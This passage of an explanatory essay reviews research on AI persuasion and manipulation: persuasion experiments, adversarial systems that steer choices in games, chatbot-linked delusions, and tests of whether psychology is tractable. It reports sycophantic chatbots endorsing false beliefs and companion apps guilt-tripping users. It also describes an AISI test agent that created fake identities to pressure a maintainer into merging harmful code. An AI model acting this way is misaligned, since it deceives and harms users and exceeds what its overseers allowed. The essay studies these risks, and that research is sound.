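The AI systems lost their lead only when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over it, while the AI systems had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI systems and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The AI systems also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

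AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume, and there is no sign that the systems understood their listeners better than the debaters did. Short messages also leave less room for tailoring, so the experiment can't rule out that tailoring contributed something. But a persuader who can make many claims doesn't need to know which one will work. If each claim has a 5% chance of winning over a particular listener, 12 claims give a 46% chance of success (1 − 0.95^12), and 37 claims give 85%.

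Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation but can't separate it from two others, that each claim may persuade people a little more or that people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Listeners did not filter the claims for accuracy. Their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05).

### Donations and self-interest

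In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

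Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, and the donations don't refute this. It makes more sense to judge the donors' interest by whether they would consider the donation a mistake than by whether they lost money, since every present leaves the giver with less. The charity was real and the sum was small. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI system gave neither detectably more nor less than the control group. People who felt cheated would probably have given less. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave away a £20 bonus, and the objection is at least as strong when the bonus is £1.

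The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, which is that trained humans are already close to the limit. In text conversations, AI systems did much better than experienced canvassers at both changing opinions and raising money. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that, on political opinions at least, AI won by writing faster and was no more skilled at equal speed. They could add that people have tools at work, but the experiment stopped them from pasting in prepared text. A canvasser with ready-made paragraphs might close much of the gap. For risk planning, though, it matters little whether an advantage comes from speed or skill, because a system used to cause harm would write at full speed.

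Donations and opinions also have to be studied separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. A persuader who ranks messages by how much they change opinions may therefore choose the wrong one for getting people to act. A simulation might not reveal the mistake, because the language models that Li and Ji tested exaggerated the link between attitudes and action.

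### How long the change lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the contests with debaters and canvassers, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

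The two sets of figures come from different models and issues, but together they suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and more slowly later. If an effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten months, but about 14% of AI's effect survived. That surviving effect is small, but it is evidence that some participants really changed their minds, since people who had only given the answer they thought the researchers wanted would have had little reason to repeat it months later.

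How much it matters that the effect fades depends on how long the persuader needs it to last. Fading over several months makes no difference to someone who needs a password the same day. Keeping an official's support for several years would require repeated conversations, and no one has yet established whether these add to the effect or only restore it.

### Steering choices in simple games

Modelling the listener added little to the persuasiveness of political arguments, but it can help a great deal when the persuader controls what a person experiences. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built systems that steer people in laboratory games. Such a system could in principle learn by practising on people, but it would need far more practice than volunteers could provide, so the researchers worked in two stages.

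The researchers first trained a neural network on records of people playing a game in the ordinary way, until it could predict a player's next choice. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this simulated player, rewarding it whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, the adversary played against new people. In two of the three games, the first network tracked the real player's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary, which used it to choose its next move.

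In the first game, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it tries to make the player prefer one square, the target. If players had responded only to the number of rewards available, they would have chosen each square about half the time. The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time.

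In simulated games, the adversary starts by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player has settled on the target, the adversary assigns the other square's rewards to rounds when the player is unlikely to choose that square, so that the player won't see them. If the player strays, the adversary rewards the target more often for a while. If the player tends to alternate, the adversary waits until they have just tried the other square without success, then puts a reward there for the next round, when they will probably go back to the target.

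Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to steer a standard learning algorithm. Against this adversary, simulated humans chose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% against the adversary trained on human data. Measured from 50%, about two thirds of the human-trained adversary's effect depended on having a model of people in particular.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game and launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice influence people more effectively than general psychological principles do. The adversary's result is some evidence for quantitative models, though it doesn't show how well a good psychologist would have done.

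The second game tests self-control. Players see 350 shapes and must press a key for the common ones but not for the rare ones. The adversary could only decide when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about the player's responses. These limits kept its influence small. Players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random.

The third game is about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and can send some to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to return. The adversary played the partner. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, started with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second version, trained with the same method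 to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them.

All three games were much more constrained than everyday life, because players had only a few possible actions and the adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events. The first network had also learned from hundreds of people playing the same game. Its success is strong evidence that people are predictable in a familiar, repetitive task, but weak evidence that psychology is tractable.

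Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that a good adversary pushes people into circumstances that rarely arise in ordinary play. The first network has few examples of those circumstances, so its predictions are less reliable where the adversary depends on them. This problem is likely to grow as situations become more complex. The researchers kept the network small to limit it, but real players still chose the target less often than simulated ones, 70% of the time compared with 76%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of volunteers may have differed, but errors in unfamiliar circumstances could also have contributed.

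Later experiments applied the two-stage approach to tasks closer to office work than choosing between squares. The researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations. People's decisions moved towards the chosen targets, and many of them noticed nothing odd about the explanations. However, these people were already using the system's advice to make a well-defined decision.

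### Higher stakes and less willing targets

Participants in these experiments had very little to lose. Those in the 2026 donation experiment were asked to give up at most £1, and a wrong choice between two squares cost a cent. It isn't clear how the results would change if the target risked a job or a prison sentence. A person with much at stake may check the claims, which would weaken a persuader who relies on making many of them. But someone facing a hard decision may also be more eager for information. Hackenburg and colleagues list votes and large donations among the outcomes that still need testing.

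The persuaders were also strangers, and they had a median of 14 minutes to discuss a policy. Much real persuasion happens between people who know and trust each other, and a new AI system may be at a disadvantage there. A system that someone talks to every day could build trust and renew its effects before they fade. But familiarity has limits. In experiments with simple images and sounds, people's liking for something rises over the first few exposures, peaks after 10 to 20, and then declines.

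Researchers have tested the effect of suspicion only indirectly. The consent form in the 2025 experiments told participants that they might talk to an AI model, and the models still moved their opinions by 9.4 points on average. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But people can know that they are talking to a machine without suspecting that it is trying to harm them. The participants had also chosen to take part, and people who refuse such conversations may respond differently. Training can make people warier. Psychologists have found that explaining manipulative techniques in advance helps people recognise misinformation, although the effect seems to start fading after about two weeks.

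Competing messages may be the most important omission for politics. The 2026 experiments compared AI's results with those of debaters, but each participant heard only one side in each conversation. If both sides of a campaign used equally persuasive systems, their effects might largely cancel. Even a single dissenting voice can matter. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room did, but only 5–10% of the time when one other person disagreed with the group.

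In an informal test in 2025, a newsletter writer for the prediction-market site Manifold promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no", and invited the site's users to persuade him to settle it as "yes". He initially gave them about a 20% chance. Users who had bet on "no" argued back, and he noticed that each side tried harder when the other did. After a month of threats, jokes and personal appeals, he settled on "yes", partly because users had pledged about $4,000 to charity. The test involved only one man, who had little at stake, and the persuaders were human. One reader objected that the donations were the only serious inducement, and offering a donation requires much less insight into a person than finding the words that would change his mind.

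## Observation outside the laboratory

Field evidence covers the high stakes and long exposure that experiments leave out. Manifold's writer had little to lose, and volunteers in persuasion experiments usually talk to a chatbot for only a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, people can lose jobs and marriages over what they come to believe, and some use the same chatbot for a year or more. But field evidence usually lacks a control group, so we can't tell what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Often we also don't know how many people could have been affected, so we can't calculate how common the effect is.

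### Delusions and chatbots

Psychiatrists and journalists have described people who developed delusions, or whose delusions worsened, during long conversations with a chatbot. A delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence doesn't shift. The press usually calls this "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports that these people typically have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that can also occur in psychosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) instead uses "AI delusions", which describes a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

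*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one patient, Ms. A. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT told her that she was "at the edge of something" and that a door was waiting for her to knock again. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her delusions disappeared with medication. She had also been taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, which her doctors reduced or stopped, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause.

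*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group collected through its website. About half came from the people affected and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of these, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. About one report in six mentioned a lost job, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and four described a death by suicide. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 reports that included it, whereas conversations in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes.

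People sent in these reports because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the collection can't show how common such harm is. The contents also depend on who was reporting. Someone who no longer recognises the problem is poorly placed to report that loss of insight, and relatives and friends mentioned it 37.9 percentage points more often than the affected people did.

Reported cases of delusions involving chatbots often had other possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases from the press, including a 30-year-old with no psychiatric history who developed delusions of grandeur. The person was severely short of sleep, and one 48-hour period included more than 1,400 messages, or about one every two minutes. People in a manic state sleep little and talk a lot, so the heavy use may have been a symptom as well as a cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were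 corroborated by a chatbot* attributes another case to substance use. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### How often it happens

Two searches of hospital records and one company estimate do provide a denominator. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of psychiatric records in central Denmark. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate for all ChatGPT users.

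| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients whose psychosis chatbot use seemed to worsen | 215,712 mental-health patients | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | 38 patients whose mental illness chatbot use seemed to worsen | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users whose messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania | All users in a given week | 0.07% |

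The two figures of 0.07% agree only by coincidence. The Danish study counted apparent harm to patients, including harm related to eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI counted possible signs of illness in anyone, whatever the cause. Its figure amounted to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, and users would send many worrying messages even if the chatbot harmed nobody.

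OpenAI also warns that screening for something so rare produces false alarms. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in trouble and a detector classifies 99% of people correctly, whether they are in trouble or not. Among a million users, it will flag 99 of the 100 who are in trouble and about 10,000 who are not.

The Vanderbilt figure, about one patient in 7,700, is the best available estimate of how often clinicians record such cases. Two researchers read the notes and a third settled their disagreements. The figure probably misses many cases, because a clinician had to learn about the chatbot use and record it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, says his 38 patients are a small part of the total. Some of the recorded patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Neither hospital study gives a rate per chatbot user, since nobody knows how many of the patients used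 one.

Medical notes also distort proportions, because psychiatrists have little reason to record neutral chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe. Notes at Vanderbilt recorded harmful use by 28 psychotic patients and neutral use by 17, but this doesn't mean that chatbots harm three in five psychotic patients who use them.

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among the neutral users. These findings fit the idea that a chatbot mostly strengthens tendencies people already have, and that people are easiest to influence early in an illness.

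### Training on approval

A chatbot can learn to endorse people's beliefs without anyone planning it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

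OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score a model's replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A modest change in the weights given to quality and user approval can make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 for quality and has a 90% chance. If quality and approval count equally, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.70. If approval counts for 65% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71.

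Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But a small group of ordinary users had tried the update and liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. That trial could hardly have caught the problem because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether people liked the replies.

Training of this kind can exploit a human weakness that nobody has identified. Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs-up ratings by 0.2 percentage points, from 50% to 50.2%. No user would notice, but with 2 million ratings of each style, the difference is four times its standard error. It is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and training can reinforce the flattering style. Some orchids evolved to resemble female wasps without having any model of a wasp, because the flowers that attracted more males left more seeds. A chatbot's training can likewise reinforce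 any habit that raises ratings, including habits that psychologists have not named.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had a language model grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by agreeing that a government was plotting against the user. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations.

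The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. These figures are probably lower bounds, because the researchers could see the harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

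Most often, the user asked Claude to confirm the false belief, Claude did, and the user built on the answer. Claude seldom invented the belief. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings would tend to make the problem worse.

The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the grading model's scores fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so a "moderate" conversation that the model called "severe" counted as agreement. When fewer than one conversation in a thousand is severe, a few such errors can greatly change the rate.

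OpenAI's training rewarded approval and didn't target any particular belief, so none of this amounts to steering. Users of flattering chatbots have come to believe in conscious machines, divine missions and secret surveillance, depending largely on what they brought to the conversation. A chatbot that agreed with whatever Ms. A said would have been little use to someone who wanted her to support a sugar tax.

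A developer could use the same kind of training to steer users toward a chosen behavior by rewarding purchases or time spent instead of approval. AI companion apps are a mild example. Researchers found that 37–40% of the apps' replies to a user's goodbye applied emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. These replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by provoking curiosity or anger. But the same few tricks worked on many people, and staying a little longer has almost no downside for a user. Getting one particular person to do something risky is much harder.

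### Attempts on chosen targets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded an attempt of this harder kind in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. One agent tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes for maintainers to approve. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

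Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 10 runs are poor evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI has not yet determined when the agents understood that the people involved were real.

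Unlike the flattering chatbots, this agent was trying to get a particular person to do a particular thing. Its failure is little evidence of how often such attempts would fail. Even if 95% of attempts succeeded, one in 20 would still fail. The target was also unusually well prepared, since part of a maintainer's job is to reject bad code. AISI judges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

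Human fraudsters have succeeded with AI tools. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (computer-generated imitations) of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the email that began the fraud, but found the call convincing. To get the exact action they wanted, even with high stakes, the fraudsters needed to know how the company worked, but perhaps little about the employee except that staff usually follow a finance chief's instructions.

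Researchers have measured the effects of some influence operations aimed at whole populations. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared roughly 1,500 American users' potential exposure to these accounts with the users' answers to repeated surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

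The operation's choice of audience helps explain the result. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it. Posts from American politicians and news media also far outnumbered the Russian ones. The study shows that an operation can reach a large audience without detectably influencing it, but it couldn't rule out a very small effect or effects on other platforms. A post in a crowded feed is also a much weaker tool than a chatbot that answers objections.

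### What the record leaves out

A failed manipulation is more likely to be discovered than a successful one, because the target of a successful one believes he made up his own mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that people recognise and report 5% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The record will contain five successes and 180 failures, so the success rate will appear to be 2.7% instead of 10%. Most of the Claude users who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. AISI discovered its agent's behaviour only because of an unusual data transfer, and it is now checking past tests for similar cases it missed.

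Striking harms, on the other hand, attract too much attention relative to ordinary use. A newspaper will report on someone who ends up in hospital after sending a chatbot hundreds of messages, but not on the many users who ignored its flattery. Companies that sell influence also have reasons to exaggerate what they can do. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became famous for claiming that it could target voters by personality, then admitted that it had not used the method in Trump's 2016 campaign.

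Selection also affects when the cases appear to have begun. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. But only 86 reports gave a date, and the support group began collecting them in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best. Chatbot use was also growing. The GPT-4o update fell within this period but lasted only a few days, so it can't explain most of the cases, although milder flattery before and after it may have contributed.

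Even a biased record can show that something is possible. Ordinary commercial training has produced a chatbot that encouraged people's anger and impulsive behaviour, and an AI agent has tried to deceive a particular person without being told to. The evidence that chatbots cause delusions is weaker, but chatbots have endorsed delusions in enough cases to take long exposure seriously, including in scenarios where someone gradually comes to trust an AI adviser. In most of the strongest reported changes, vulnerable people changed in ways that nobody had chosen. Humans planned the Arup fraud, which is the one clear success against a chosen target.

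None of these cases shows an AI system both planning and completing such a deception by itself, but that is only weak evidence that it can't be done. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it has already happened, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the 50% estimate only to 44% (0.4/0.9).

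## What results would show that psychology is more tractable than assumed

Successful manipulation tends to stay hidden, so observation alone is unlikely to settle whether psychology is tractable. Experiments could come closer, though no single experiment can test everything that tractability requires. Five kinds of result would each give evidence about part of it.

| Test | Result for tractability | Result against it |
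|---|---|---|
| Personal data | On new questions, they close at least half the gap between demographics and the ceiling | They close less than a tenth of it |
| New situations | Predictions stay nearly as accurate as in familiar ones | Accuracy falls to that of a simple baseline |
| Costly action | Most targets take a specified action that few people would otherwise take | Few do, or only those already inclined to |
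| Resistance | At least half the effect survives a warning, an opposing adviser and several months | The effect disappears |
| Growth | Better models or more data keep bringing predictions closer to the ceiling | Scores level off far below it |

The thresholds of a half and a tenth are arbitrary, but researchers should choose some threshold before they collect data. Otherwise, they could present almost any result as a success.

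### What laboratories and institutes already measure

AI developers have started to treat manipulation as a danger to test for. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for manipulation to its safety framework, to flag models whose manipulative abilities could lead to severe harm. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

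In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her team's work at AISI, Gausen describes five evaluation methods. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model agrees to influence someone. Automated conversations test it on a simulated user, and expert red teams try to provoke bad behaviour. After release, developers can search chat logs for effects on real users. The first two methods are the most common because developers can repeat them regularly, but only the fifth, a randomised trial with real people, can measure what the system causes them to think or do.

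A model's willingness to persuade is a poor guide to its ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. A model that refuses might still be very persuasive if someone removed its safeguards. To address this problem, Anthropic evaluated a version of Claude Mythos Preview with less harmlessness training, according to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The model ran campaigns on a simulated social media platform, including one meant to suppress voting. This tests whether a model can organise a campaign and get past moderators, but not whether the campaign would keep real people from voting.

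Google DeepMind has also tested Gemini 3 Pro on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. For half of these people, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to take steps such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

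In the policy conversations, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet it was about equally successful either way, so counting tactics in a transcript is a poor way to measure their effect. The comparison with cards measures how much better Gemini did than a one-sided leaflet, so it leaves out any effect of the leaflet itself.

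These evaluations test for harmful behaviour and its effects. None directly measures how well a model can predict the person it is talking to, so tractability needs separate tests.

### Personal data and the ceiling

Peng and colleagues found that giving digital twins 500 answers about a person barely improved on predictions from demographics alone. To find out how much better a predictor could do, researchers have to ask people the same new questions twice. Suppose, for illustration, that people's first and second answers correlate at 0.64. A predictor with perfect information about each person's usual answer would then correlate with a single answer at √0.64, or 0.8, and explain 64% of the variance. With demographics alone, Peng's twins explained about 2%. To close half the gap between 2% and 64%, a model would have to explain about 33%, which requires a correlation of about 0.57.

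In a convincing study, researchers would interview several thousand people and collect their questionnaire answers, messages and purchases. They would then test how well a model predicts choices that none of this material mentions. Adding one source of data at a time would show what each contributes. The researchers would also have to vary the number of people in the training data. If predictions were still improving at the largest number, a poor result might only mean that the model had seen too few people.

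Researchers aren't allowed to read private messages without consent, and a participant can't consent on behalf of the friends who wrote half of them. Volunteers could instead run the model on their own devices, using only their side of the conversation, and share only its predictions with researchers. People who agree to this may be unusually open, which could make them easier to predict than most.

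### Situations unlike the training data

Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini's success in one domain did not reliably predict its success in another. It did best on finance and worst on health, where Gemini without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. The health cards were unusually effective, which may explain part of the difference. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

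Psychology could be tractable despite such variation. If a model had forecast in advance that Indian participants would respond differently, and by how much, that would be good evidence that it could predict behavior in more than one setting. The test is therefore whether predictions stay accurate as conditions change. Researchers could start with new people doing a familiar task, then introduce new messages, new topics and finally new rules. They would record the model's predictions before each step and compare them with simple baselines, such as a forecast of no effect.

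Researchers can't skip this by checking whether simulated answers look realistic in the new setting. For the climate experiment they simulated, Li and Ji listed the ten countries where a GPT model came closest to people's individual answers and the ten where it best estimated the effects of messages. Only three countries were on both lists.

Ethics boards often wouldn't let researchers create the situations that matter most for risk, such as an emergency or a threat of dismissal. But researchers can forecast how people will respond to changes that somebody else is about to make. If a canteen manager has already decided to let diners name their own price, a model could predict what each consenting diner will pay, and the researchers could seal the predictions until the first week is over. This would put no one at risk and would test whether the model can predict what people do in a new situation,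 though not whether it can steer them.

### A specified and costly action

So far, AI systems have mainly persuaded people to take actions that require little effort. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who wanted to sign a petition had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. In the first experiment, talking to an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. When the same people could raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this increase depended partly on a single petition.

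The effects on behaviour were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting a supporter to sign takes much less insight than getting a reluctant person to sign. The choice of strategy made fairly little difference, since all eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points.

For a harder test, researchers could draw the target action by lot after recruiting the participants, so that the persuader can't pick something they were already inclined to do. They would preregister the study by publishing the action, the method and the standard for success before they begin. Some participants would receive an appeal tailored to them, some the best general appeal, and some a neutral conversation. If 5% acted after the neutral conversation, 20% after the general appeal and 70% after the tailored one, that would be strong evidence that the persuader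 had a useful model of individuals. If 70% acted after either appeal, the persuader would still be steering people reliably, but by using what they have in common.

The obstacle is that the participant has to lose or risk something by acting. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements, then explained the deception in a video followed by a compulsory quiz. Participants in the finance task could risk a small bonus, but only on the investment plan they had chosen themselves. Risking it showed confidence in that plan, which may not have been the one Gemini promoted.

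Games offer a better substitute, because they can give people a reason to resist. Gausen describes experiments in which 16,000 people talked to a partner and had an incentive to withhold secret information if that partner was an AI system. She reports that AI systems were better than humans at extracting it. Researchers could raise the stakes by giving each player €200 to keep unless they reveal the secret, although people may guard a windfall less carefully than their savings. Nobody seems to have a full solution. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

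### Warning, time and opposing advice

People often sleep on a major decision or ask a friend first, so a persuasive effect that lasted only because nobody challenged it would be a weak basis for a plan. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a little of AI's effect on opinions lasted for months, but they had not preregistered this follow-up, and participants heard no opposing adviser during the conversation.

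Repeated contact might make people easier to persuade. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people, led by her colleague Hannah Kirk, in which researchers varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with the user. People grew to want more of its company while enjoying it less. The trial did not test whether the system could steer them to a particular action.

Researchers could test resistance to persuasion by dividing participants into four groups that receive a warning, an opposing adviser, both or neither, and questioning them after a day, a month and six months. The warning should tell people the system's goal for them and that it may mislead them. The adviser should have as much time and as good a model as the persuader. If an effect of 12 points without opposition were still 6 points after six months in the group with both protections, that would be evidence that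 the system can steer people reliably. An effect that vanished as soon as the adviser spoke would be evidence against this, even if it was large at first.

An ethical study could not leave people believing a harmful falsehood for six months or cut them off from friends who might correct it. The persuader can instead argue for one side of a policy that informed people disagree about. The warned groups are easier to justify than the others because the warning tells them in advance much of what the others learn only at the end.

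### Rising performance

If psychology is tractable but today's models are too weak to exploit it, more capable models should be more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* runs the same experiments with 19 models, a design that could test this. It found a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, raising the average effect from 9.4 points to 20 would take about 4 million times as much compute (10^(10.6/1.6)). Developers may reach 20 points sooner by other means, such as better post-training.

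Models could become more persuasive without understanding people better, simply by writing faster. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their length and pace. Researchers would therefore have to hold length and speed constant, and test separately how well models predict people. They could keep a panel's answers secret, give each new model 10, 100 or 1,000 facts about each person, and plot how well it predicts the answers against the ceiling. Each test would need new questions, because a newer model might have seen the old ones in training.

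The data for such tests are dangerous because transcripts that record how far each conversation moved the listener could be used to train a more persuasive model. They also often contain personal details. An AISI policy forbids sharing the transcripts with third parties, so Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations, their code and the measurements. An institute could also keep the full records private and run other researchers' analyses on them, which would allow some independent checking.

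### How far one result should move a planner

Suppose a planner starts with a 20% probability that psychology is tractable. She thinks one of these tests has a 60% chance of giving a positive result if psychology is tractable and a 20% chance if it isn't. These numbers are invented. A test can give a positive result even if psychology isn't tractable because it can have flaws, such as questions too similar to the training data.

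Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases that match her beliefs, psychology is tractable in 200, and the test is positive in 120 of those. It isn't tractable in the other 800, and the test is positive in 160 of those. So a positive result should raise her estimate from 20% to 120/280, or 43%. The test is negative in 80 of the tractable cases and 640 of the others, so a negative result should lower her estimate to 80/720, or 11%.

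One success would therefore still leave tractability less likely than not, at 43% by her estimate. A second would raise that estimate to 69% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both studies used the same volunteers and similar questions, one flaw could have produced both results, so the second should raise her estimate much less.

The same calculation shows that failure by today's models is weak evidence about people. Suppose a weak model would pass a test with probability 0.1 if psychology is tractable and 0.05 if it isn't. Its failure should lower the probability that psychology is tractable only from 20% to 19%, because the model would probably have failed either way. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to human psychology. For example, Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards made Gemini less engaging on health. Failure becomes informative when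 strong models of different kinds, trained for the task and given rich data, all stop improving at about the same point below the ceiling.

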